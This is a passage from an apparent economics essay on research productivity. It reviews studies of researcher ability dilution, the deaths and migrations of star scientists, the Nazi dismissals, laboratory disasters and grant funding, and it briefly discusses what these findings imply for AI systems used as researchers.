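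The estimated return to research, r, is considerably higher if expansion has lowered researchers' average ability. In the 2024 draft's main example, productivity grows 1.5% a year and the number of researchers 2.6%. If average ability stays constant, φ is −0.72 and r is 0.58. If it has halved, research effort has grown only about 1.4% a year, so φ rises to 0.07 and r to 1.08. Both calculations set λ to 1.

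Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by a wage, which does not remove this effect. Suppose 100 researchers earn $100,000 each, and are later replaced by 200 who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. Both groups cost $10 million and have the same total ability, but dividing by the average wage gives 100 effective researchers in the first case and 200 in the second. Bloom and colleagues used the wages of college-educated men in general, so the problem arises to the extent that graduates as a whole became less able. Ekerdt and Wu attribute almost all of the dilution to this decline in graduates' ability.

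Dilution stops once the share of people who become researchers stops rising, unlike the duplication that λ captures. If the population doubles and the same share goes into research, there are twice as many researchers at every level of ability. Treating all of the past decline in research productivity as permanent would therefore be a mistake in long-run forecasts. But halving average ability would explain only a twofold fall in research productivity, and Bloom and colleagues' published estimate is a 41-fold fall since the 1930s. Most of that decline would remain unexplained, even allowing for the different periods.

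### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate depends most on the assumption that earnings became more unequal only because of selection. New technology, or a change in how companies reward their best people, could also have widened the gaps. Ekerdt and Wu also assume that the distribution of ability in the population did not change and that abler people are more likely to attend college, citing a good deal of earlier research for the latter. Their estimate therefore covers only the effect of changes in who enters research. If schools and universities improved, the average researcher in 2021 could be better than the estimate implies.

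Expansion may also have admitted talented people whom discrimination had kept out. Ekerdt and Wu tested an extreme case by attributing every gap between groups to differences in ability. When they grouped people by sex and race, the estimated decline was almost unchanged, at 53.1%. When they compared immigrants with US-born workers, the estimated decline since 1970 was 31.7% instead of 37.6%. These tests do not cover everyone whom poverty once kept out of college, and the Olympiad results suggest that such people could matter.

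Evidence that doesn't rely on pay also suggests that expansion lowers researchers' average quality. Ekerdt and Wu compared two generations of Americans who took the same aptitude test and found that scores were lower and more widely spread among the later generation's scientists and engineers, but not among other workers. They also report that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. This is weaker evidence about ability, because inventors may now need longer to learn their field. The most direct evidence is from Denmark, where the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy expanded enrollment, according to a study Ekerdt and Wu cite.

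Together, these results make it likely that expansion lowers researchers' average quality to some extent. The figure of one half is much less certain, because it comes from a model that uses earnings to estimate ability.

### What companies pay for top AI researchers

AI companies now pay a few researchers as if quality varied enormously from one researcher to another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In July, Bloomberg reported that Meta had hired Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models, with a package worth more than $200 million over several years. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Under the method of Bloom and colleagues, Deitke would count as 625 researchers if the average skilled wage were $100,000.

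Such offers reflect what a company expects to gain from a hire compared with the next-best candidate, not what the person has already produced. A small difference in skill can justify a large difference in pay when expensive equipment multiplies its effect. If a company spends $20 billion a year on computing power and one researcher helps it use that power 1% better, the improvement is worth $200 million a year, even if the researcher is not hundreds of times as able as a colleague. On this reading, high pay suggests that talent and computing power are complements, because each additional chip makes good judgment about how to use it more valuable.

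Competition between companies can raise researchers' pay without speeding up progress. A company that hires a competitor's researcher also weakens the competitor, and may learn which of its unpublished methods work. Two companies could bid a salary up to the full value of winning a market, even though the field would advance just as fast whichever of them employed the researcher. So although the offers are good evidence that executives believe in exceptional talent, we can infer little from them about how much faster AI would improve with more of it.

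Copying an AI system doesn't lower average quality, since the thousandth copy is as able as the first. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, estimates of r based on the number of human researchers are therefore too low for AI, by a factor of nearly two in their main example. But identical copies may try the same ideas, and so duplicate more work than a varied group of people would. They also share the same weaknesses. If progress depends on rare researchers with exceptional judgment, even a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may not be able to replace one.

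## Deaths, expulsions and migrations of scientists

Citation counts measure how much attention a star scientist's papers received, but not how much the star helped others make discoveries. Economists call the effect of one researcher's work or presence on the output of others a spillover, and they have studied it by tracking the people around scientists who suddenly died or left. If the star was helping them, their output should fall relative to that of similar scientists who did not lose a star.

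Ordinary departures are a poor test of how much a scientist contributes to colleagues' work. Scientists often change universities because a department is in decline or a topic is yielding fewer results, and in those cases their colleagues would have published less anyway. A fatal heart attack is unrelated to how well the collaborators' research is going, so it comes close to a natural experiment.

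### What collaborators lose when a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, a 2008 working paper published in a journal in 2010, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang began with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession. Scientists counted as elite if they had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, or won a major award early or midway through their careers. The economists kept those who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research, then dropped 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death, leaving 112 stars. On average, these stars died at 57, after publishing about 140 papers and receiving nearly $11 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research.

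They then traced 5,267 collaborators, defined as US medical faculty members who had published at least one paper with one of these stars. A scientist's output tends to rise and later decline with age, so a collaborator's output might have fallen even if the star had lived. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore matched nearly every collaborator with a scientist of similar career age and publication record who had worked with a star who did not die. They estimated the effect of the death as the change in the collaborators' output minus the change in the matched scientists' output. They measured output by the number of papers, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations.

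The collaborators' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group, partly because the star could no longer write joint papers with them. Without those papers, the fall was 5.3%. It took three or four years to become statistically detectable and showed no sign of recovery, whereas grief would more likely cause an immediate drop that fades. The delay makes sense if collaborators can keep using the star's last ideas for a while and feel the star's absence most when they next apply for a grant, typically after three to five years.

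The loss is surprising because most of these collaborators no longer worked with the star. The median collaborator had published one paper with the star, and the most recent joint paper was on average nine years old. The average star had 47 such collaborators. If each lost 5.3% of their independent output, their combined loss was about the output of two and a half average collaborators, on top of the loss of the star's own work. This assumes nobody else makes up for the loss.

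Azoulay and his co-authors tested several explanations for the collaborators' losses. One was that the collaborators now lacked skills they needed for current projects, in which case those who had worked with the star often or recently should have lost the most. They did lose slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance. Another was that stars had helped their collaborators get funding, but the loss was no larger when the star, or the star's other coauthors, had sat on the NIH panels that review grant applications. The star's former students, whom a powerful mentor would presumably have protected, if anything lost less than other collaborators.

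The overlap between a collaborator's research topics and the star's predicted the loss better. The economists measured this overlap by comparing the keywords on the two scientists' papers. Their estimates imply that the quarter of collaborators with the most overlap lost about 17% of their output, while the others lost between 6% and 7%. Working at the same institution as the star made no detectable difference. Collaborators of the most-cited stars lost about 11%, compared with 3% for those of other stars, but collaborators of the best-funded stars didn't lose noticeably more than the rest.

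These comparisons favor ideas over resources, but they are weaker evidence than the main result. The difference by keyword overlap is only just statistically significant, and the difference by citations falls short of the usual threshold. A seat on a panel is also a crude measure of power. Azoulay and colleagues concede that stars may have helped their collaborators in ways the data don't capture, for example by influencing journal editors.

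### What happens to the star's field

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by following star scientists' research topics instead of their collaborators. It studied 452 life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, about half of them after a long illness.

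The study depends on how it defines a subfield. The 2015 working paper by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin gives the example of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died of cancer in 2003. In 1998 his laboratory published an article on how yeast forms spores. PubMed, a database of medical research, lists 72 other articles as closely related, based on their keywords, titles and abstracts. Those articles, whoever wrote them, make up one of Herskowitz's subfields. The economists built 3,076 such subfields around recent papers by stars who had died, and about 31,000 around similar papers by living stars. They left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

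After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield and scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, both relative to the comparison subfields. The increase amounted to more papers than the decrease because collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the total. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, collaborators would write about two fewer and everyone else about eight more. The estimated rise in total papers is about 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

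The outsiders' additional papers were unusually influential. The table sorts papers by their eventual citations relative to all medical papers from the same year.

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in outsiders' papers after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
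| Top 1% | +38% |

Only the last three changes are statistically significant. Most of the growth came from newcomers to the subfield, not from the star's existing rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research from other areas, and many of their papers did not cite the star. There is little sign that they overturned the star's findings.

Hardly any of the 452 stars could have kept outsiders out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on an NIH review panel and three others had edited a journal. But the number of papers by outsiders rose by 13% after the deaths of the more-cited half of the stars, and by only 4% after the deaths of the rest. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders tend to avoid a field that already has a dominant figure. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where the star's surviving collaborators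 held much of the funding. These comparisons are only correlational because, although the timing of a star's death may be random, the most eminent stars are not randomly distributed across fields.

The deaths of relatively young stars account for most of the effect, while those of older stars made little difference. This doesn't quite fit Planck's picture of an old guard that must die off. It is also doubtful whether science as a whole moved any faster. The newcomers' total output did not rise, because they wrote papers in the star's field instead of elsewhere. Those papers attracted many citations, but nobody knows what the same people would have discovered if they had stayed in their previous fields.

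In an early draft, the estimated fall in collaborators' papers was about 40%, according to PBS NewsHour's *Does science advance one funeral at a time, researchers ask* (2016), but the published figure is about half that. The estimated rise in outsiders' papers barely changed, from 8% to 8.6%. The fall among collaborators is also smaller when the economists combine all of a star's subfields into one, so its size is less certain than that of the outsiders' gain. The conclusions became more cautious too. In the 2018 revision of the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", and they mentioned caps on the funding of any one laboratory as a possible remedy. The published article makes no policy proposals.

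The two star studies are compatible, even though one finds a lasting loss and the other finds new growth, because *Superstar Extinction* follows collaborators and the later study follows topics. A collaborator of Herskowitz who gave up yeast spores for another subject would count as a loss to the subfield but might publish as much as before. This may partly explain why collaborators' papers fell by a fifth within the stars' subfields, while their total output fell by only 5% to 8%. *Superstar Extinction* does not cover the outsiders who benefited. A star's death therefore harms the collaborators more than the field, at least once other scientists have had a few years to move in.

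### The deaths of ordinary inventors

The collaborators of a star scientist who died might have suffered just as much from losing any colleague they knew well. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) offers a way to check, because most of the inventors whose deaths it studies were not stars. Using US patents and tax records, the economists identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and had applied for an average of 2.5 patents. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age and with the same number of applications, then compared the co-inventors of the deceased with those of the living, about 14,000 people in each group.

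Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. Averaged over all the years after the death, patents were down about 9%, close to the 8.2% for the collaborators of stars. Losing an ordinary partner thus seems to reduce output about as much as losing an eminent one.

However, the deaths of ordinary inventors and of stars affect their collaborators' work differently. When Jaravel and his co-authors excluded patents filed jointly with the deceased, the survivors' patenting fell by about 3% on average, so an ordinary inventor's death mostly ends joint projects. The output of stars' collaborators still fell by 5.3% when joint papers were excluded, so more of the damage affected work in which the star had no direct part. This comparison is rough because it sets patents against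 papers and companies against universities.

Ability also mattered among the inventors, as the effect was much larger when the deceased was in the top 2% by citations. Survivors in the lowest quarter of earnings lost about $2,700 a year after the death of a co-inventor with similar pay and about $6,600 after the death of one in the top quarter, though both estimates are imprecise. The death of a lower-paid co-inventor had no statistically significant effect. But survivors also lost income when the deceased had earned about as much as they did, and the average effect remained when the economists excluded the stars.

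They attribute most of it to "team-specific capital", the skills and knowledge that are useful only within a particular partnership. The loss was greater for pairs who had worked together for longer or more recently, which was not clearly true of the star scientists and their collaborators. This pattern is easier to explain if partners gradually learn to work together than if they suited each other from the start.

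Coworkers who had never shared a patent with the deceased did no worse after the death. They even filed slightly more patents, perhaps because the death freed up a promotion or part of a budget. Jaravel and colleagues also found no effect on the co-inventors of the deceased's co-inventors. A company that replaces a dead inventor with an equally able one restores its headcount and the average quality of its inventors, but rebuilding the partnerships may take years. Economists' usual measure of research effort (F) does not include these partnerships.

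### The Nazi dismissals

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from public service, including the universities. Anyone with a Jewish grandparent counted as Jewish. By the end of 1934, between 13% and 18% of researchers at German universities had lost their posts, according to *Peer Effects among Researchers within University Departments* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese summary of Fabian Waldinger's research on the dismissals. The researchers who lost their posts included several Nobel laureates and had, on average, better records than the colleagues who stayed. Some departments lost more than half their scientists, while others at the same university lost none.

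The government chose its victims by ancestry and politics, not by how well their departments were doing. Waldinger could therefore compare departments that lost many people with those that lost few to study how the losses affected the students and professors who remained.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied doctoral students in mathematics, a field in which about 18% of German professors lost their posts. Raising the quality of a student's professors by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average department and one better than five out of six, increased the chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. It also increased the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points and the chance of the student's work ever being cited by 16 points. Times Higher Education reported that the students of highly cited professors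 suffered most from the dismissals.

The professors who stayed were much less sensitive to the loss of colleagues in their department. In a draft covering all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, Waldinger (2009) found no evidence that the number or quality of scientists in a department affected their colleagues' output. The result held under many changes to the method. However, Jaravel and colleagues cite Waldinger's estimate that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a physicist's output by 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%.

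*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) attributes the contrast between professors and doctoral students to their networks. Established professors exchange ideas with coauthors in other cities, whereas doctoral students don't yet know anyone outside their department. The studies of deaths are consistent with this explanation, since collaborators at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere, and the deceased inventors' coworkers were not worse off. A brilliant scientist seems to do little for colleagues in the same department unless they work together.

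The department may still matter, because Waldinger's data on professors end in 1938, five years after the dismissals and before most of the students had built their own careers. A department that trains worse mathematicians may itself be weaker a generation later. The departments also lost the work of the dismissed scientists, and Waldinger later compared that loss with the effects of wartime bombing.

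### Where the émigrés went

Many of the dismissed scientists moved abroad, so their effect on the countries that received them can also be studied. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger, compares US patenting in the research fields of chemists who came to the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. This helps separate the émigrés' effect from the many other causes of change in US chemical patenting at the time. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

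The émigrés may have found jobs in America because companies there were already becoming interested in their specialties. Moser and her co-authors therefore made a second comparison based on the fields of all the dismissed chemists, including those who never reached the United States, since the Nazis had not chosen whom to dismiss according to the needs of American industry. This comparison also showed a substantial increase in invention. The émigrés drew new people into these fields, but inventors already working in them did not become more productive.

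This seems at odds with the star studies, in which newcomers arrived after an eminent scientist had died. But the émigrés brought expertise to a country where fewer people had it, so anyone who wanted to use it had a reason to join them. The stars who died had worked in their subfields for years, and outsiders may have expected to learn less from them than they would lose by competing with them. The same scientist could attract newcomers at one stage of a career and deter them at another.

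A later migration had a less welcome effect on the scientists already in the country. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, nearly a tenth of the total, and many settled in the United States. Soviet mathematicians had been strong in some areas, such as differential equations, and had done little work in others. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, compared American mathematicians who worked in the Soviet specialties with those who didn't.

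American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or to stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The Americans who were there before the influx published less in total. The newcomers' papers filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the influx made the total output of American mathematics much larger than it would have been.

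The limited number of jobs and journal pages is a more likely reason for the disappointing total than a lack of new ideas. The Soviets brought ideas that were new to many Americans, because the two communities had had little contact during the Cold War. Suppose universities have 1,000 posts for mathematicians and journals print 2,000 papers a year. If 100 excellent newcomers take posts, 100 other mathematicians must leave. The journals still print 2,000 papers, so the number of papers would not rise even if the average paper improved. Chemical companies, by contrast, could hire more chemists when they expected a profit, and the patent office does not limit the number of patents it grants. This may explain why the German chemists enlarged their fields while the Soviet mathematicians mainly displaced people, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

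The Soviet result is therefore evidence that more researchers add little when something else they need stays fixed, but only weak evidence about the value of additional researchers in themselves. For the mathematicians, the fixed input was posts and journal space, a complement in the terms of the economists' equation. A government can expand these more easily than the supply of mathematical talent.

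### How much of a scientist's value these studies capture

All of these designs measure what happens to other people. Suppose a star who works alone writes half of a field's important papers. If the star dies and everyone else carries on as before, the estimated spillover is zero, even though the field has lost the source of half its important papers. The economists could not add the star's missing papers to the total, because they do not know how many more the star would have written or how soon someone else would have found the same results.

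The 452 stars also died late in their careers, at a median age of 61, and the subfields that gained most from a death were those in which the star's research had already been losing momentum. A field probably loses less from such a death than it would have if the star had died at 30, before making the discoveries that earned their reputation. Azoulay and colleagues think the stars' overall contribution was probably positive.

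Another difficulty is that a 31% rise in one group of fields relative to another could come from new inventors or from inventors who gave up other work. The newcomers to subfields whose stars had died had moved from elsewhere. None of these figures can therefore be used to estimate λ or the return to research (r), which depend on how a whole field responds when its total effort changes.

Research that depends on expensive equipment may also respond differently to a star's death. Azoulay and his co-authors warn that where scientists need scarce machines, the rules of access probably favor insiders, so an outsider with a good idea may still be unable to enter the field. They could test this only indirectly, using subfields with many clinical trials, which require large organizations. The effects in those subfields were about the same size as elsewhere, but the estimates were imprecise. Hardly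 any of the subfields resembled particle physics, where a handful of very large teams share one machine, or the training of the largest AI models.

An AI system as good as a star scientist could be worth more than a human one, because a company could run a copy as a collaborator for every team, whereas the average star in *Superstar Extinction* had 47 collaborators. Scientists seem to pass on ideas by working together, so the benefit would depend on how well the copies collaborate with people and each other, and on whether teams have the computing power to test their suggestions. However, after a star died, a disproportionate share of the most influential new papers came from outsiders who brought ideas from other fields and had stayed away while the star was alive. If copies of one model did most of the research in every field, they could discourage other approaches much as a dominant scientist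 does, and there would be fewer outsiders with a different background to try them. Companies could reduce this risk by using several different models and reserving some computing power for unfashionable ideas, but we can't tell from these studies of human scientists how much variety would be enough.

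## Equipment, grants and laboratory size

Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* uses the Nazi dismissals and the wartime bombing to compare how losing scientists and losing facilities affected university departments. The data cover physics, chemistry and mathematics at 35 German and Austrian universities, at seven dates between 1926 and 1980.

The air forces were hardly accurate enough to target particular departments. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers came within five miles of their destination, according to the 2012 draft of Waldinger's study, and one raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities. Later raids were more precise, but many targeted city centers, and no Allied directive listed a university as a target. Waldinger took the extent of the damage from reports in university archives, which departments had written when requesting money to rebuild. He measured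 output by papers in leading journals.

Losing 10% of scientists, or about one person in an average department, lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of buildings lowered it by 0.05. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961 and were slightly ahead in 1970, perhaps because they had rebuilt to a higher standard. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980.

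The effects of losing scientists lasted longer than those of losing buildings, which is surprising because a university can fill a vacant post faster than it can rebuild an institute. Output stayed lower mainly because departments hired weaker scientists afterwards, especially where the dismissed scientists had been outstanding. Some departments also stayed smaller, which explains part of the decline. Losing someone from the top 5% of scientists lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Eminent scientists attract other good ones, and a department without them may recruit badly for decades.

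Waldinger estimates that by 1980 the dismissals had reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by 9,576 papers, or a third, while bombing had reduced output by 1,028 papers, or about 6%. The dismissed scientists published only 1,181 such papers over the same years, so most of the loss must have come from weaker successors. These figures measure the loss to the departments, not to science, since a gifted physicist who chose Princeton over Göttingen in 1955 still wrote papers.

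### How far the wartime comparison reaches

The dismissed scientists made up 15% of physicists but had received 64% of the citations to physics papers published before 1933. A department that lost 10% of its scientists therefore often lost far more than 10% of its talent. This makes people look more important relative to buildings than a random loss of staff would.

The timing of Waldinger's data also makes the bombing look less harmful, because his first observation after it is from 1950, when repairs had been under way for five years. Even in that year, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two effects about one time in ten, although the gap is clearer in later years. The departments that were later bombed had also been improving relative to the others between 1931 and 1940. If they would have kept improving without the bombing, the comparison understates the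 damage it did.

The most important limit of this evidence is that these scientists used little equipment. After one raid, the University of Cologne claimed damages of about $300,000 for its entire Chemical Institute and a little over $800,000 for its Institute of Applied Physics, in 2011 dollars, according to Waldinger's study. A single modern instrument can cost more. The estimated harm from bombing was also about the same for chemists as for mathematicians, who need almost no equipment. If missing instruments had been the main problem, chemists should have suffered more, though each subject has too few departments for a precise comparison.

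The recovery also depended on a great deal of work. The universities of Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover required up to 1,000 hours of reconstruction service from their students, and most universities took until the end of the 1950s to finish rebuilding. So the results show that a department can recover once it has its buildings back, but not that it could have managed without them. Waldinger warns in *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012) that science has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, and that it is unclear how far the results apply today.

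### Fires, floods and other laboratory disasters

Damage to modern laboratories gives economists a more recent test. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, searched news archives and official records for fires, storms, break-ins, technical failures and attacks by activists. They selected 102 events between 1980 and 2012, excluding those that caused casualties among scientists or resulted from obvious carelessness. They matched each of the 244 heads of damaged laboratories with a scientist elsewhere who had a similar field, career stage and publication record.

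After the disasters, the laboratory heads published 16% fewer papers than their counterparts, or 18% fewer when papers in more prestigious journals count for more. There was no sign of recovery 20 years later. The number of papers that ended up among the 5% most cited fell by about 28%, twice the drop for papers in the less-cited half. This loss is larger than the one collaborators suffered when a star scientist died.

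Baruffaldi and Gaessler had several reasons to attribute the drop in publications to lost equipment rather than to the shock of the event. Scientists in the same department whose laboratories were spared did not publish less. In most laboratory sciences, the first-named author carried out the work and the last-named author heads the laboratory that hosted it. The affected scientists published 18% fewer papers as last author but no fewer as first author, whereas demoralization would probably have reduced both.

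The effect also depended on what the disaster destroyed. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call equipment and materials generic if a laboratory can buy them, even from only a few suppliers, and specialized if the scientists made them themselves.

| Loss | Change in output | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| None (spared laboratories in the same department) | +8% | No |
| Less than $100,000 | −8% | No |
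| $100,000 to $1 million | −20% | Yes |
| $1 million to $10 million | −26% | Yes |
| $10 million or more | −21% | Barely |
| Generic equipment only | −6% | No |
| At least some specialized equipment | −24% | Yes |

In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two cancer research laboratories. The university put the cost at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Nobody sells such strains, so insurance money could not replace them. Scientists who lost only generic equipment suffered at least as much in the first two years, then recovered as the new machines arrived.

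Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain the lasting loss with a small model. A scientist spends a share i of working time building specialized equipment, K, with the help of generic equipment, G. The rest of the time goes into producing results:

dK/dt = i · G

output = (1 − i) · P · K^b

P measures how fruitful the research topic is, and b measures how much specialized equipment matters. G and P both decline at a rate d, because machines become outdated and the best questions on a topic get answered. A scientist with a long career ahead does best to build first and produce results later. After a fire, the scientist has to rebuild with older machines and never regains the previous level of K.

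Suppose d is 10% a year and b is 0.5. The scientist then spends about the first four years building equipment. If a fire destroys all the specialized equipment in year eleven and the scientist rebuilds for the same topic, output settles 42% below what it would have been. To make up for this, a new topic must be at least 1.73 times as fruitful as the old one. Without the fire, the scientist would have switched only if the new topic was at least 2.6 times as fruitful, because switching would have meant building everything again. A fire can therefore raise a scientist's long-run output by prompting a switch that did not seem worthwhile before.

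The data partly fit this. Among scientists who lost specialized equipment, those in newer laboratories published 33% less afterwards, while those in older laboratories published only 16% less. Those in older laboratories also moved further into new topics, judging by the keywords on their papers. One scientist described "a whole new career direction at age 59+" that had turned out to be very rewarding.

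New machines also seem to have helped. In the oldest third of laboratories, scientists who had lost only standard equipment (the kind sold by several suppliers) became about 63% more productive after replacing it. That figure probably comes from a few dozen laboratories at most, so its size is unreliable, but an increase is plausible. The output of DNA sequencing machines, for example, doubled almost every year during the 1990s and early 2000s.

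The evidence for these comparisons between types of loss is weaker than for the overall result. Fires happen at random, but scientists choose whether to build their own equipment, and those who do may be more committed to a single topic and find it harder to move on. Heads of older laboratories also tend to have more experience and better connections. Baruffaldi and Gaessler relied partly on a questionnaire to find out what had been destroyed, and 9% of the 16,000 scientists replied.

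Their results are compatible with Waldinger's, since the wartime departments mostly lost things that money and labor could replace. A department can also recover by hiring someone whose work never depended on the lost material, even if its existing members don't recover. Junior members of the damaged laboratories recovered more slowly than their senior colleagues, and only the person who had spent years building the equipment suffered a permanent loss.

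This makes the division between people and equipment less clear. An accountant would list a collection of genetic strains as equipment, but the fire in Santa Cruz destroyed 14 years of somebody's work. The disasters are strong evidence that scientists need what they have built up over a career, but much weaker evidence that a science budget should shift from salaries to machines, because the hardest equipment to replace was the kind researchers had spent their own time making.

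Relying on bought supplies can also hold research back if too few suppliers sell them. *Fire & mice* (Baruffaldi et al., 2020) studied scientists who lost access to laboratory mice after a fire. The loss most affected those who had no substitute, and the affected scientists turned to topics new to them. Whether such a loss lasts seems to depend more on whether anyone can supply replacements than on who made the equipment.

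### What a grant buys

Most research money comes as grants, which pay for both people and equipment, so a study of grants measures the combined effect of the two. Because better scientists win more grants, simply comparing winners with losers would be misleading.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren avoided this problem by comparing grant applications just above and just below the NIH's funding line. The agency's reviewers score each application, and it funds the best ones until the money runs out. Applications close to the line are about equally good, so the main difference between them is the money. Using applications from 1980 to 2000, Jacob and Lefgren found that a research grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%.

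This looks like a very poor return, but many scientists whom the NIH turns down find money elsewhere. Suppose the NIH rejects a request for $1.5 million and a foundation then gives the same scientist $1.2 million. A scientist who won the NIH grant would have only $300,000 more, yet an economist who sees only NIH records would attribute the small difference in their output to the full $1.5 million. The comparison also omits the papers a third scientist would have written if the foundation's money had gone to them instead.

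Competition between scientists can similarly hide the value of money. If a rejected scientist abandons an experiment, a funded competitor may carry it out, and the field loses little. But if the government cut everyone's budget at once, the competitor would have no money for the experiment either, and the foundation could not support every applicant. The effect of one lost grant is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a general cut. It also concerns applicants near the funding cutoff, not those the reviewers ranked highest.

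Funding appears more effective when research looks beyond single grants. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* examined US academic chemistry between 1990 and 2009 and found that funding had a strong positive effect on the number of articles, whether or not the count was adjusted for quality. This evidence is more relevant to government budget decisions than the effect of a single grant, but it is harder to be sure that the money caused the articles.

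When the Soviet Union collapsed, public money for science nearly disappeared, and hardly anyone else could replace it. Some scientists received no salary at all. In 1993 a foundation created by the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's pay, to every basic scientist who had published at least three papers in recognized journals since 1988. The foundation used this rule instead of reviewing proposals because it wanted to distribute the money within months.

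*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) studies a program that gave grants to more than 28,000 people, comparing scientists who just met its requirement with those who just missed it. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff, made them more likely to stay in science, and had effects that lasted for years. Ganguli concludes that extra funding can be very productive where funding is scarce.

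The $500 bought very little equipment. In the 2011 working paper, Ganguli reports that many recipients spent it on living expenses, and that the grants did most to keep people in science outside Moscow, where there were fewer other sources of money. The foundation was in effect paying trained researchers to stay when they might otherwise have left. Its larger grants, which gave the best scientists an additional $1,000 to share with their teams, also increased publications. The doubling is therefore good evidence of what a country loses when its scientists can't afford to stay in science, but not of what well-paid scientists would do with better instruments.

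*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no such effect in a later Russian program. Young medical researchers who won presidential grants went on to publish no more than rejected applicants and were cited no more often. Russian scientists had more ways to support themselves by then, which may explain the contrast, but the two programs also differed in field and method. Estimated effects varied considerably across the grant studies the paper reviews, and the largest was a gain of six articles over four years for physicists.

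Research money produces more than academic papers. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) examines how NIH funding affects patents by drug and biotechnology companies. It uses an oddity in how the agency chooses projects. A committee of specialists in one scientific method, such as cell signaling, ranks the applications it receives. The institute responsible for a disease, such as cancer, then compares the ranks from all the committees and pays for the best applications until its budget runs out.

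Two applications might both fall just inside the top 15% on the cell-signaling committee's list. If the cancer institute can pay for the top 16% that year and the heart institute for the top 14%, only the cancer project gets funded. Research areas with equally good proposals thus receive different amounts of money for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. Azoulay and his co-authors used these differences to isolate the effect of funding.

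An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure accounts for the possibility that public money replaces research that companies would have paid for themselves. About half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so a study of the intended disease alone would have missed them. Patents vary enormously in value, so it is hard to judge whether 2.3 is a lot. But the result is strong evidence that additional money achieves more than next to nothing, even though the NIH funding line alone might suggest otherwise.

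### What happens as laboratories grow

A funder with more money can enlarge existing laboratories or start new ones. Isabelle Cook, Sam Grange and Adam Eyre-Walker studied this in 2015 with data on 398 heads of British life science research groups. Larger groups published more, but doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. Their estimates imply that the head of a group adds about five times as much to its output as an average member.

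If each member contributes one unit of output and the head contributes five, a group with five members produces ten units and one with ten members produces fifteen. Output per person, counting the head, falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Two separate groups with five members each would produce twenty. Cook and her co-authors therefore concluded that small groups are the better investment unless a junior researcher costs less than a fifth as much as a group leader.

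Studies of funding find a similar pattern. *Big Science vs. Little Science* found that Canadian researchers with larger grants had more impact, but that grant size explained at most 28% of the variation in impact. Impact also rose less than proportionally with funding, so the best-funded researchers had less impact per dollar. The article also cites an earlier observation that the productivity of NIH-funded scientists levels off once their grants exceed $700,000 a year. The Canadian grants were too small to reach that point.

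Two NIH studies measured how much output each additional dollar produces for investigators with different amounts of funding. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* draws on them to argue that the return is highest at about $400,000 a year per investigator, and that the agency should therefore spread its money more evenly. The $400,000 includes overheads, which add about 50 cents to every dollar of direct project funding.

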